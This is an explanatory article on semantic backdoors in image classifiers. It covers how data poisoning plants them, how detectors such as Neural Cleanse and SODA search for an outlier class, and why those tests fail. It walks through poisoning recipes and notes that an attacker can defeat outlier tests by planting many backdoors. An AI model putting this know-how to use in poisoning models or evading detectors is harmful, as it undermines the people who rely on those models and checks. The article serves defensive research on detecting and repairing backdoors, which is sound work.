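# Causality analysis against semantic backdoors, and why outlier tests over classes can fail

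## Semantic backdoors and the search for an odd class out

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model, so that the model gives an output the attacker chose on certain inputs and works normally on the rest. The pattern or feature that activates the backdoor is its trigger. In most research on image classifiers, the trigger is an artificial mark, such as a small white square pasted into the corner of a picture. The trigger of a semantic backdoor is instead a natural feature or kind of input. A model with such a backdoor might classify every photograph of a green car as a frog, but classify red cars, blue cars and frogs correctly. The attacker doesn't need to alter the photograph, so inspecting it won't reveal the attack.

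Defenders often receive a finished model and have to decide from the model itself whether it hides a backdoor. A common approach is to compute one number for each class and look for an outlier. Researchers developed this approach for backdoors triggered by a mark pasted onto the input, and later applied it to semantic backdoors.

### What happens inside a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one number per class, called a class score or logit. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

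Layers of hidden neurons lie between the pixels and the scores. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to more complex shapes. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer.

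A training program adjusts the weights over many passes through a set of labelled examples to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Whoever controls the examples therefore has some control over the weights. The usual way to insert a backdoor is data poisoning, which means planting false or extra examples in the training set.

### From stamped digits to green cars

The standard demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. Then they retrained the network, and repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. On test images with the lit pixel, the attack failed at most 0.09% of the time. On ordinary digits, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage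 points, so a customer testing the network on them would have noticed nothing.

The target class is the class that triggered images go into, and the attack success rate is the share of them that end up there. Here that rate was above 99.9% for every pair of digits.

Gu and colleagues also poisoned a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector mistook more than 90% of the marked stop signs for speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a related version of this attack, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. A defender who searches the hidden neurons hopes to find this kind of trace.

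Semantic backdoors on unmodified images go back to Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages their updates. The attacker, one of the participants, trained on three kinds of car from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21), and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). These were all labelled "bird" (later papers often say "frog"). After a single malicious update, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time in the shared model, with no loss of accuracy elsewhere. The effect then faded as honest participants went on training. The test was narrow, though, because it used rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out photographs per trigger.

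A semantic backdoor is useful to an attacker because it works on unmodified inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without the backdoor, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of physical billboards.

Papers differ on what counts as a "semantic" trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses the word for triggers that are natural features of the image, as opposed to those someone adds to it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also includes accessories such as glasses and plausible-looking stickers. Work on detecting semantic backdoors mostly concerns the narrower sense, which still covers two rather different attacks.

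### Relabelled images and added images

*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who changes the labels of training images but not the images themselves. The attacker picks a rare natural feature, finds the training images that show it, and relabels them as the target class. In the cases the paper studies, all these images come from one class, the victim class. Its running example is a classifier of coloured digits that labels an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The classifier is right on 98.2% of clean images, and the attack succeeds 98.3% of the time.

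The attacker can tamper with part of the training data but has no access to the model and need not know its design. The defender gets the finished model from a third party and can read and change everything inside it. The defender has a small set of clean images (5% of the training set in the experiments), which need not include any examples of the trigger. The defender must determine whether the model has a backdoor and, if it does, name the victim and target classes and then remove the backdoor.

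In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) treat the party that trains the model as the possible attacker. This attacker leaves the existing labels unchanged and adds images from outside the task to one of the classes. For CIFAR-10, they chose a class at random and added every image from one broad category of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. A classifier of animals and vehicles might then learn to label all flowers as "truck".

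There is no victim class here, since a flower belongs to none of the ten classes. A clean model also has to assign the flower to some class, so one flower classified as a truck doesn't prove there is a backdoor. The sign of a backdoor is that the model classifies nearly all flowers as trucks. The clean models that Berta and colleagues trained assigned the chosen images to the chosen class at about the rate of chance. They argue that an outsider could hardly carry out such an attack by planting bad data for others to collect, because the added pictures have nothing to do with the task. This is why suspicion falls on the provider.

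The defender is a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training service while posing as an ordinary customer. The authority supplies the dataset and knows the full training recipe. It can't repeat the training and compare the weights, because large parallel computations don't give exactly the same result twice, and a dishonest provider could blame any difference on this variation. But it can train its own models with the same data and recipe, some clean and some backdoored, and check which of them the provider's model resembles.

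Relabelled images and added images pose different detection problems. With relabelled images, the defender has a finite number of ordered pairs of victim and target to check, 90 in a ten-class model. The defender also has a useful place to start, because an ordinary photograph of a car already shares wheels and windows with the green cars that trigger the backdoor. With added images there is no such pair, the trigger could be almost anything outside the task, and the defender's clean pictures may have nothing in common with it. When Berta and colleagues fed outside images to clean models, the models assigned far more of them to some classes than to others, which makes a planted backdoor harder to tell from a natural quirk. However, the authority has the whole training set and the recipe, much more than Sun's defender has. A detector that does well against relabelled green cars may therefore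 do badly against added flowers, and vice versa.

### How Neural Cleanse finds an odd class

*Neural Cleanse*, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, set the pattern for later detectors. It defines a backdoor as needing a trigger that someone adds to the input, and classes the mislabelling of a natural image (a photograph of Obama with the label "Bill Gates") as ordinary poisoning. It was therefore not designed to detect semantic backdoors.

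They reason that a small patch can push any picture into a class with a backdoor, while pushing every picture into a class without one requires changing a large part of each picture. So the defender can measure how much change each class requires.

For each class the defender searches for a pattern Δ, which is a set of pixel colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The altered version of a picture x is

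x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Starting from a set of clean pictures, an optimisation program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(class under test, model's output on x′) + λ · |m|

The first term shrinks as more pictures move into the class under test. The second term measures the size of the trigger, where |m| is the sum of all the mask values (the L1 norm). The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in the class. This kind of search is called trigger inversion. The defender runs it once for each class and records the size of the resulting trigger.

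The remaining step is to decide whether the smallest of these sizes is suspiciously small. In an invented example, a model has five classes with trigger sizes 52, 55, 50, 58 and 20. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 52. The distances from the median are 0, 3, 2, 6 and 32, and the median of these distances, 3, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD, here 1.4826 × 3, or about 4.45. The index is 32 / 4.45, or about 7.2, for the class with size 20 and about 1.3 for the class with size 58.

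With the constant 1.4826, the index is roughly the number of standard deviations between a size and the middle, provided the sizes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Half of all values in such a distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle, and 1.4826 is 1 divided by 0.6745. About 95% of values lie within two standard deviations, so an index above 2 counts as an outlier. Wang and colleagues flag only outliers on the small side, which in the example means any trigger smaller than about 43.

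The test uses the median and the MAD because one extreme value hardly changes them, whereas it pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 47 and the standard deviation is 13.8, so the size of 20 lies 1.96 standard deviations below the mean and narrowly escapes detection. The median and the MAD do need most of the classes to be clean. Wang and colleagues assume that they are, arguing that an attacker who plants many backdoors is more likely to get caught. But an attacker who knows about the test may plant many backdoors to defeat it.

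The method worked well against backdoors triggered by added marks. All six backdoored models in the main experiment had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. In the digit model, the search recovered a trigger of size 12 in the right corner, where the true trigger was a white square of size 16. But in a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the test flagged 23 classes that were not targets along with the real one.

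Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) observe in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that most later detectors that work on a finished model have kept this form. The detectors differ in what they compute for each class, but they flag a model when one class's number is an outlier. Yang and colleagues point to two weaknesses, even when only one class is under attack. A faint trigger may not move the target class's number far enough, and a class with very distinctive natural features may have an extreme number in a clean model.

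### Why a green car has no small trigger

The original experiments showed a hint of this problem. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on their traffic signs in steps, from 1.6% to 25% of the image. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels (the images are 32 by 32), the trigger for the target class was about as large as the triggers for clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold.

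Green paint is a harder case than a big square. It covers most of the car, and the car's outline and position change from photograph to photograph, so no small patch in a fixed place can stand in for it. The search also looks for one pattern that works on pictures from all the other classes, whereas the attacker trained this backdoor to act only on cars. For backdoors that act on only some classes, Wang and colleagues suggested running the search separately for every pair of source and target classes, which worked on a digit model with a stamped trigger. But this method still ranks the pairs by trigger size, and a natural feature doesn't ensure a small trigger.

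Sun and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 21 models, 14 of them with semantic backdoors. It classified 13 of the 14 as clean and identified the wrong target class in the other. It also raised a false alarm on three of the seven clean models. On CIFAR-10, it flagged "cat" in a backdoored model whose real target was "truck", and also in two clean models. Small changes are probably enough to make a model classify other CIFAR-10 images as "cat", whether or not it has a backdoor. The researchers conjecture that Neural Cleanse missed the semantic backdoors because natural features have no fixed size and are often large.

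Berta and colleagues found that K-Arm, a newer detector that also looks for small triggers, did no better than guessing against their added-image backdoors on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They give much the same explanation for this result.

If trigger size is the wrong thing to measure, a defender can still look for the odd class out using another measure. Sun and colleagues did this with SODA, which scores each class by how the hidden neurons contribute to it.

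## How SODA finds and removes a semantic backdoor

SODA (Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation) grew out of CARE, an earlier method for repairing faulty neural networks that Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) presented in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*. Three of SODA's four developers had also worked on CARE. CARE looks for the neurons that cause a fault and changes only those, much as a programmer debugging software looks for the faulty lines and changes only them.

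The user first supplies a number y that measures the misbehaviour. For an unfair model, y might be the difference between the outputs for two people who differ only in gender. For a model with a backdoor, it is the output for the target class. CARE then estimates how much each hidden neuron contributes to y, takes the top 10% and adjusts only the weights of those neurons. It finds the new weights with particle swarm optimisation, a search that tries out 20 sets of weights at once and moves each set partly towards the best one found so far. The search minimises

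(1 − α) · misbehaviour + α · (1 − accuracy)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of keeping the model accurate.

In the paper's running example, a network predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The chance of a favourable prediction differed by 1.3 percentage points between women and men. CARE adjusted 13 neurons and reduced the gap to 0.7 points, while accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. On three image classifiers with a white square as the backdoor trigger, CARE cut the attack success rate from over 98% to under 1%.

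In those backdoor repairs, however, y was the output for a known target class, and the researchers recovered the trigger with Neural Cleanse. A defender who suspects a semantic backdoor knows neither the target class nor the trigger, and Neural Cleanse is poor at finding them. SODA therefore measures the neurons' contributions to every class and uses the results to look for the target class. Later work, including *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025), takes up the causal approach to repair more generally.

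### Intervention and correlation

Both methods describe a network as a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has variables to be explained, a function that computes each of them from its causes, outside variables that are taken as given, and a probability distribution over those outside variables. In a network, the explained variables are the neurons, the functions are the weighted sums and activation functions, and the outside variables are whatever determines the input picture.

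The formalism separates seeing from doing. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a drug whose use depends on age. Young patients may not need the drug, patients over 70 may be too frail for it, and age also affects how fast people recover. Comparing the patients who took the drug with those who didn't therefore mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. An experimenter who decides who gets the drug avoids this problem. Pearl writes do(x = 1) for setting x to 1 from outside, and the average causal effect of the drug on recovery y is

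E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where E stands for an average.

The same confusion can arise inside a classifier. Suppose two neurons both become active when a picture contains wheels, but only one has a nonzero weight to the "car" logit. Across a set of photographs, both activations correlate with that logit. If the defender changes the neurons one at a time, only the connected neuron affects it.

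This kind of experiment is much easier on a network than on patients. The defender has every function in the model, can set any neuron to any value, and can then recompute everything downstream. No hidden factor can confound the result the way age can with patients.

Sun and colleagues also contrast their causal approach with gradient-based methods, which they regard as measuring statistical correlation. This seems too strong. The gradient of a logit with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the logit changes as the neuron's activation changes, so it measures the effect of a very small intervention. A large intervention gives the same rate if the relation is linear, but can give a different one if it is nonlinear.

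### Measuring a neuron's contribution to a class

SODA's measure is the causal attribution of a neuron x to a class c:

CA = | E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)] |, with x′ = a · x + b

Here y_c is the logit of class c. The defender gets the first average by running clean pictures through the unaltered model, and the second by running the same pictures with the neuron's activation x replaced by x′. Sun and colleagues set both a and b to 1, so the intervention adds 1 to the neuron's activation. If the "frog" logit averages 2.0 before the change and 2.3 after it, the attribution is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the logit fell to 1.7, because the formula drops the sign.

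The constant b lets the defender test neurons that the defender's clean pictures don't activate. A neuron that serves the backdoor may respond to green cars and little else, and the clean pictures may contain no green cars. The neuron's activation on those pictures is then zero, so deleting it or multiplying it by some factor changes nothing. Adding 1 switches the neuron on, and the defender can then see which logits it changes.

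Earlier causal measures, including CARE's, set a neuron to a range of values and average the results. They usually take this range from the neuron's activations on the available inputs, which is uninformative if the neuron is inactive on all of those inputs. They also need a separate set of runs for each value, whereas SODA needs only one intervention per neuron.

### When the attribution is only a weight

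SODA applies the measure to the last dense layer, on the grounds that it is closest to the prediction. ("Dense" means that every neuron in the layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before.) If the neurons under study feed the logits directly, the formula becomes much simpler. Each logit is then a weighted sum

y_c = w_c1 · x_1 + w_c2 · x_2 + … + w_cn · x_n + constant

Adding 1 to neuron x_i changes this sum by w_ci for every picture. The average change is therefore also w_ci, so the attribution is |w_ci|, the absolute value of a single weight. The defender could read it from the model file without running the model on any pictures.

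For other values of a and b, the attribution would be

|w_ci| · | (a − 1) · E[x_i] + b |

With a linear final step, the pictures affect the attribution only through the neuron's average activation E[x_i]. Sun and colleagues include the product a · x so that the measure accounts for the neuron's original value, but setting a = 1 cancels that value out. b then multiplies every attribution by the same number, so its size doesn't affect the comparison between classes.

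Whether this applies to SODA depends on details that the paper doesn't fully settle. The outputs must be logits and not probabilities, because softmax isn't linear. They evidently are, since the values printed for the digit example go as low as −2.55. The neurons must also come before the logits, and the published correlations, which lie between 0.45 and 0.74, indicate that they do. One illustration in the paper has ten classes and ten neurons in the last dense layer, which could suggest that the neurons are the logits themselves. If they were, adding 1 to a neuron would raise the output for its own class by 1 and leave the others unchanged, so every class would have a correlation of exactly −1 with the rest.

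Sun and colleagues don't specify whether they change each neuron before or after its activation function. In the standard versions of DenseNet (the design in the digit example) and ResNet, the only dense layer is the one that produces the logits. Its inputs have already been through the activation function, so intervening on them would meet the condition. A VGG network has several dense layers with activation functions between them, so the order matters there.

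Suppose the intervention came before the activation function, and that function were a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron at 0.4 would go to 1.4, and its logits would move by the full weight. A neuron at −0.4 would go to 0.6, and its logits would move by 0.6 times the weight. A neuron at −3 would go to −2, remain silent and get an attribution of zero. Attributions would then depend on the pictures, but the offset would fail for the deeply silent neurons it is meant to reveal. If the intervention comes after the ReLU, the offset works on every silent neuron, and the attribution is the weight.

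The measure still has some use, because a weight is a real causal effect and there is independent evidence that backdoors leave traces in the final weights. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that the weights leading to a target class often have a visibly different distribution from those leading to other classes. Their detector needs no data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, describes a version of the test. The defender adds up the weights from the last hidden layer to each class, then uses Dixon's Q-test to check whether one total is unusually large. This test compares the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour with the range of all the values.

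According to the report, positive weights accumulate at the target class because the network has to send any input with the trigger there. This reasoning fits a stamped mark that works on every picture. It is less clear whether it fits green cars, where the backdoor only has to act on one class. The test also sums the weights with their signs to measure their overall size, while SODA drops the signs and compares patterns.

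### Finding the target class

Sun and colleagues expect a semantic backdoor to change which neurons support a class. For example, neurons that respond to green and to wheels might together support "car" in a clean model but "frog" in the backdoored one. The frog class then relies on an unusual set of neurons, and SODA tries to find the class that does this.

SODA first groups the clean pictures by label, and each group is a source class. For each source class, the defender measures the attribution of every neuron to every output class. A ten-class model with 500 neurons gives 10 × 10 × 500, or 50,000 attributions. For a single source class, such as ships, each output class has a list of 500 attributions.

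SODA then compares each class's list with the average of the other nine, using the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the lists rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

Suppose there are four neurons, and the other classes' average attributions for them are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A class with attributions 2, 2, 4 and 4 has a correlation of 0.89 with this average, because the same neurons matter most. A class with 4, 1, 3 and 2 has a correlation of −0.4, and doubling its attributions would not change that. This step would therefore miss a backdoor that only strengthened every connection to the target class by the same factor, although the sum of the weights might reveal it.

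The comparison gives one correlation for each pair of source class and output class, or 100 in a ten-class model. SODA averages these over the source classes to get one score per output class. If the attributions are only weights, they are the same for every source class, so each score is the average of ten identical numbers.

The last step is an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse. SODA looks for a class whose correlation is abnormally small. If it finds none, it classifies the model as clean and stops.

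The table ranks the scores in the paper's example, the coloured-digit model that classifies an 8 on a blue background as a 3.

| Output class | 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the other classes | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The median is 0.68. Class 3 lies 0.23 below it, and half of the classes lie within 0.035 of it, so the median absolute deviation is 0.035. The anomaly index of class 3 is

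0.23 / (1.4826 × 0.035) = 4.4

which is well above the threshold of 2. The next lowest score belongs to class 8, the victim class, with an index of about 1.5. SODA correctly names 3 as the target.

However, the paper defines the MAD as the mean of the absolute deviations, while Wang and colleagues use the median, which is the usual definition. The mean here is 0.053, which lowers class 3's index to 2.9. Class 3's own deviation of 0.23 makes up more than two fifths of the total, so it inflates the MAD it is measured against. The constant 1.4826 also applies to the median. For normally distributed values, the mean absolute deviation has to be multiplied by about 1.25 to get the standard deviation. The paper's wording may just be a slip, and class 3 is an outlier on either definition.

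### Finding the victim class

SODA next looks for the victim class, the one whose pictures the backdoor causes the model to misclassify. It assumes that the trigger works together with ordinary features of that class. In the digit example, the shape of an 8 should push the answer partly towards 3 even on a red background.

The defender therefore runs clean pictures from every class except the target through the model, without intervening on any neurons, and records the average logit of the target class. The table ranks the values that Sun and colleagues report for target class 3.

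| Source class | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit for "3" | 1.67 | 1.08 | 0.24 | −0.29 | −1.11 | −1.37 | −2.12 | −2.27 | −2.55 |

They flag class 8 as abnormally large. It is the largest value, and it is the right answer, but it doesn't pass the test that the paper describes. The median is −1.11, class 8 lies 2.78 above it, and the median absolute deviation is 1.16. The anomaly index is

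2.78 / (1.4826 × 1.16) = 1.6

which is below 2. Without the constant 1.4826 it would be 2.4, and class 8 would pass.

Using the mean deviation doesn't rescue the result. The next table gives the indices for both steps under all four combinations.

| Deviation | Constant | Class 3 as target | Class 8 as target | Class 8 as victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.4826 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Median | none | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
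| Mean | 1.4826 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | none | 4.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

With a threshold of 2, only the mean deviation without the constant reproduces the paper's result, in which class 3 is the sole target and class 8 is the victim. The median without the constant gives class 8 a value of 2.3, which would flag it as a second target. However, that value comes from correlations rounded to two decimals, and the unrounded ones could bring it below 2. The program may also simply pick the largest logit, in which case no threshold matters here. Sun and colleagues may well have run a different rule from the one they printed. Berta and colleagues, who tested SODA themselves, found that its code repository recommends more than one parameter setting.

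A weak result in the victim step does less harm than one in the target step, because SODA has already flagged the model as backdoored by then. But classes that resemble the target will score high whether or not there is a backdoor, which fits the narrow margin here. An 8 looks rather like a 3, and so does a 5, which has the second highest value in the table.

Sun and colleagues add a check to distinguish backdoors from natural resemblance between classes, which they argue works in both directions. Their example is the Caltech101 classes "face" and "face easy", where pictures from either class produce a high logit for the other. A backdoor from 8 to 3, however, should raise the logit for "3" on pictures of 8s without raising the logit for "8" on pictures of 3s. SODA therefore discards candidates that show the effect in both directions, but only when the outlier test has flagged several victim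 classes. If the test flags only a natural lookalike, SODA accepts it as the victim.

The step also assumes that there is a victim class. With added images, such as flowers labelled "truck", there is none, and the class with the highest logit for "truck" will probably be the one that looks most like a truck.

### Making pictures that set off the backdoor

Once SODA has identified the target and victim classes, it tries to remove the backdoor by retraining the network. The defender has no correctly labeled green cars to train on and doesn't know that green is the trigger, so SODA has to generate substitutes.

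It takes a clean picture from the victim class and changes the pixels step by step to maximise

f_t(i) − λ · ‖i‖²

where i is the picture, f_t(i) is its logit for the target class, and ‖i‖² is the sum of its squared pixel values. The second term discourages extreme pixels, and Sun and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.9. The optimisation runs for up to 2,000 steps and stops early once the model assigns the picture to the target class with enough confidence. They normally make 100 such pictures.

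The procedure adapts a technique for visualising what a network associates with a class. The original technique starts its search from a random picture. Sun and colleagues start from the victim class instead, because they expect the search to keep some of that class's features and add the missing one. For example, a car would keep its wheels and gain something that the model treats as green.

The formula doesn't guarantee this. The penalty applies to the whole picture, not to its distance from the starting picture, so only the starting point and the early stop keep the result close to a real car. The search may also raise the logit for "frog" in other ways, such as by adding features of an actual frog or a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. The manufactured pictures are useful if they activate the same neurons as the real trigger, whether or not they look like it, but the defender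 can't check which neurons the real trigger activates directly without some real triggered pictures.

### Retraining the responsible neurons

SODA uses the attributions again to decide which weights to change. It selects the neurons whose attribution to the target class is unusually large, again using a test based on the MAD, and calls these the responsible neurons. It lets only the weights on paths through these neurons change, which should preserve what the network has learned about other classes.

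However, the selection can't isolate the backdoor. A neuron that responds to real frogs also has a large effect on the "frog" logit, and so does a neuron that strongly lowers that logit, because the attribution ignores the sign of the effect. Retraining these neurons could damage the model's ability to recognise frogs, so SODA mixes clean pictures into the training.

The loss to be minimised is

L = L1 − α · L2

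Both parts use cross-entropy. For one picture, this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a chosen class. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

L1 covers both the clean pictures and the manufactured ones. The chosen class for a clean picture is its normal label, so this part of L1 preserves accuracy. Manufactured pictures are assigned the victim class, which is the label of the picture from which the search started. For example, if the model now classifies a distorted 8 as a 3, it has to be trained to classify it as an 8 again.

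L2 is the cross-entropy for the target class, computed only on the manufactured pictures. Because L2 has a minus sign in the loss, training increases it, which lowers the probability of the target class. The number α sets the weight of this term. The paper gives no value for α, but Sun and colleagues omit it from the loss in their conference slides, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

Suppose the model gives a manufactured picture a probability of 0.05 for "8" and 0.90 for "3". Its contribution to L1 is −log 0.05, or 3.0, and its contribution to L2 is −log 0.90, or 0.1. With α = 1, the combined loss is 2.9. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss becomes −2.9.

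For a single manufactured picture with α = 1, the loss simplifies to log(p_t / p_v), where t is the target and v the victim. Under softmax this equals the target logit minus the victim logit, so training keeps pushing the two logits apart at a steady rate even after the picture is back in the right class. With L1 alone the push would fade, because −log p_v levels off near zero. The extra push may help to remove the backdoor thoroughly, but the loss sets no point at which it stops. The clean pictures limit it, as does the short training of at most five passes through the data.

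SODA changes the weights by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. At each step, it computes how the loss responds to each adjustable weight and moves that weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because this loss has a gradient, SODA doesn't need CARE's particle swarm.

In the digit example, Sun and colleagues used 100 manufactured pictures, the defender's small set of clean ones, and five passes. The attack success rate, measured on real 8s with blue backgrounds, fell from 98.3% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.5%. The manufactured pictures were evidently a good enough substitute for real ones here. Results on their other models were similar.

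### What happens if detection names the wrong classes

The target class determines which neurons the repair may change, in which direction the search distorts the pictures, and which probability L2 reduces. If SODA identifies "truck" as the target when the real target is "frog", it retrains the neurons responsible for "truck" on cars that it has distorted to look like trucks. This could weaken the real backdoor if some neurons serve both classes, but only by accident.

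Choosing the wrong victim class does less damage. If SODA picks 5 instead of 8, it still retrains the neurons that support "3", which probably include those behind the backdoor. But the manufactured pictures then start as 5s, so the model learns to keep distorted 5s out of class 3. These pictures may never combine an 8's shape with a blue background. After training, the model could classify all of them correctly and still classify a blue 8 as a 3.

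If SODA wrongly classifies a backdoored model as clean, it does not repair the model. SODA repairs one pair of classes at a time, so a second backdoor with a different target can survive the removal of the first unless SODA also detects its pair of classes.

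## What the developers' experiments showed

To test SODA, Sun and colleagues trained 21 networks on six image datasets, seven of them clean and 14 with a semantic backdoor. They trained one clean network and two backdoored ones on each dataset, then repeated all three with a larger network for CIFAR-10. For each backdoor, they picked the natural feature by hand and the target class at random.

| Images | Classes | Network | First backdoor | Second backdoor |
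|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | ResNet18 and ResNet50 | Green car as frog | Car in front of a striped wall as truck |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | VGG11 | "Turn left" on a dark background as 20 km/h limit | "Keep left" on a dark background as end of speed limit |
| Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothes) | 10 | MobileNetV2 | T-shirt with horizontal stripes as pullover | Plaid shirt as coat |
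| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 10 | DenseNet | 8 on blue as 3 | 2 on black as 3 |
| ASL Alphabet (sign-language letters) | 29 | MobileNet | A in good light as E | Z in poor light as L |
| Caltech101 (photographs of objects) | 101 | ShuffleNetV2 | Black-and-white brain as Garfield | Kangaroo on grass as "face easy" |

The backdoors worked on 83% to 100% of the triggered test pictures, 97.2% on average. The backdoored networks were at most about four percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. The defender's clean data amounted to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10 but fewer than five per class, on average, for Caltech101. Sun and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the averages.

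### Do the attributions point to the right neurons?

The developers began with a preliminary study using triggered pictures, which a real defender wouldn't have. In each of the 14 backdoored networks, they looked for neurons with unusually high activations, first on triggered pictures and then on clean ones. They called neurons that stood out only on the triggered pictures "guilty" and those that stood out only on the clean pictures "benign".

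They then used only clean pictures to compute every neuron's causal attribution to the attacker's target class, and listed the neurons with unusually large values. On average, the list contained 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of the benign ones. For comparison, they tried influence estimation, which in its simplest form measures how much the output changes when a neuron is removed. It flagged a smaller share of the guilty neurons (63.2%) than of the benign ones (76.4%).

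SODA's offset probably explains the difference. If the neurons feed the logits directly, removing a neuron gives an attribution equal to its weight times its average activation. A backdoor neuron would therefore score low with removal and high with SODA if it had a large weight but barely activated on clean pictures.

The study supports the repair step more than the detection step, because Sun and colleagues already knew the target class and measured attributions only to that class. The result suggests that a defender who has identified the right target class will retrain most of the guilty neurons, but a target class can have many guilty neurons without standing out from the other classes. The paper also gives only percentages. In a hypothetical network with 20 guilty neurons and 200 benign ones, the list would contain about 18 guilty neurons and 53 benign ones.

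### Detection

SODA flagged all 14 backdoored networks, identified the correct victim and target class in each, and flagged none of the seven clean networks. The analysis took between 3 seconds and 3 minutes per network.

Luck can't explain SODA's results, because a ten-class network has 90 ordered pairs of victim and target classes, each traffic-sign network has 1,806, and each Caltech101 network has 10,100.

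The method's success rate on other networks of the same kind is much less certain. A detector that finds only 81% of backdoors would still find all 14 about one time in twenty, so the result is compatible with a true detection rate of 81% (a one-sided 95% bound). Correctly identifying all seven clean networks is compatible with a true negative rate of only 65%, or false alarms on about a third of clean models. A defender who screens many models, few of them backdoored, would need a much tighter bound on false alarms.

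Even these bounds are valid only if the networks are independent draws from the population of interest. They aren't fully independent, because two of the 14 backdoors are the same CIFAR-10 attacks in a larger network. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of networks for choosing SODA's settings. When Berta and colleagues ran SODA on three sets of CIFAR-10 models with backdoors from added images, Youden's J (the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, so guessing gives 0) was 0.07, 0.14 and 0.64.

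Sun and colleagues ran several other detectors on the same 21 networks. EX-RAY outputs a probability that the model is backdoored, and in the table anything above 50% counts as an alarm.

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged (of 14) | With the right pair of classes | Clean networks flagged (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| EX-RAY | 9 | No pair reported | 0 |
| K-Arm | 7 | 0 | 3 |
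| Influence estimation (two versions, same results) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The influence-estimation row comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Sun and colleagues kept their own procedure and changed only how they measured a neuron's importance. When they measured it by removal, the procedure found the green cars, one traffic-sign backdoor and the striped T-shirts, but missed or misidentified the other 11. The choice of intervention evidently matters a great deal.

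In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed K-Arm to speed up trigger inversion, not for this task. K-Arm works in rounds, usually spending the next round on the candidate whose trigger is shrinking fastest, instead of completing a search for every class or pair of classes. They tested it on more than 4,000 models from the TrojAI competition and explicitly left large triggers out of scope.

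K-Arm wrongly reported the letters M and N in both backdoored sign-language networks, and G and H in the clean one. The letters in each pair have similar hand shapes. In all three Caltech101 networks it wrongly reported the same two classes, "face easy" and what is presumably its near-duplicate, "face". K-Arm has a check for similar classes, which assumes that a small trigger between them should be easy to find in both directions, but the check evidently missed these pairs.

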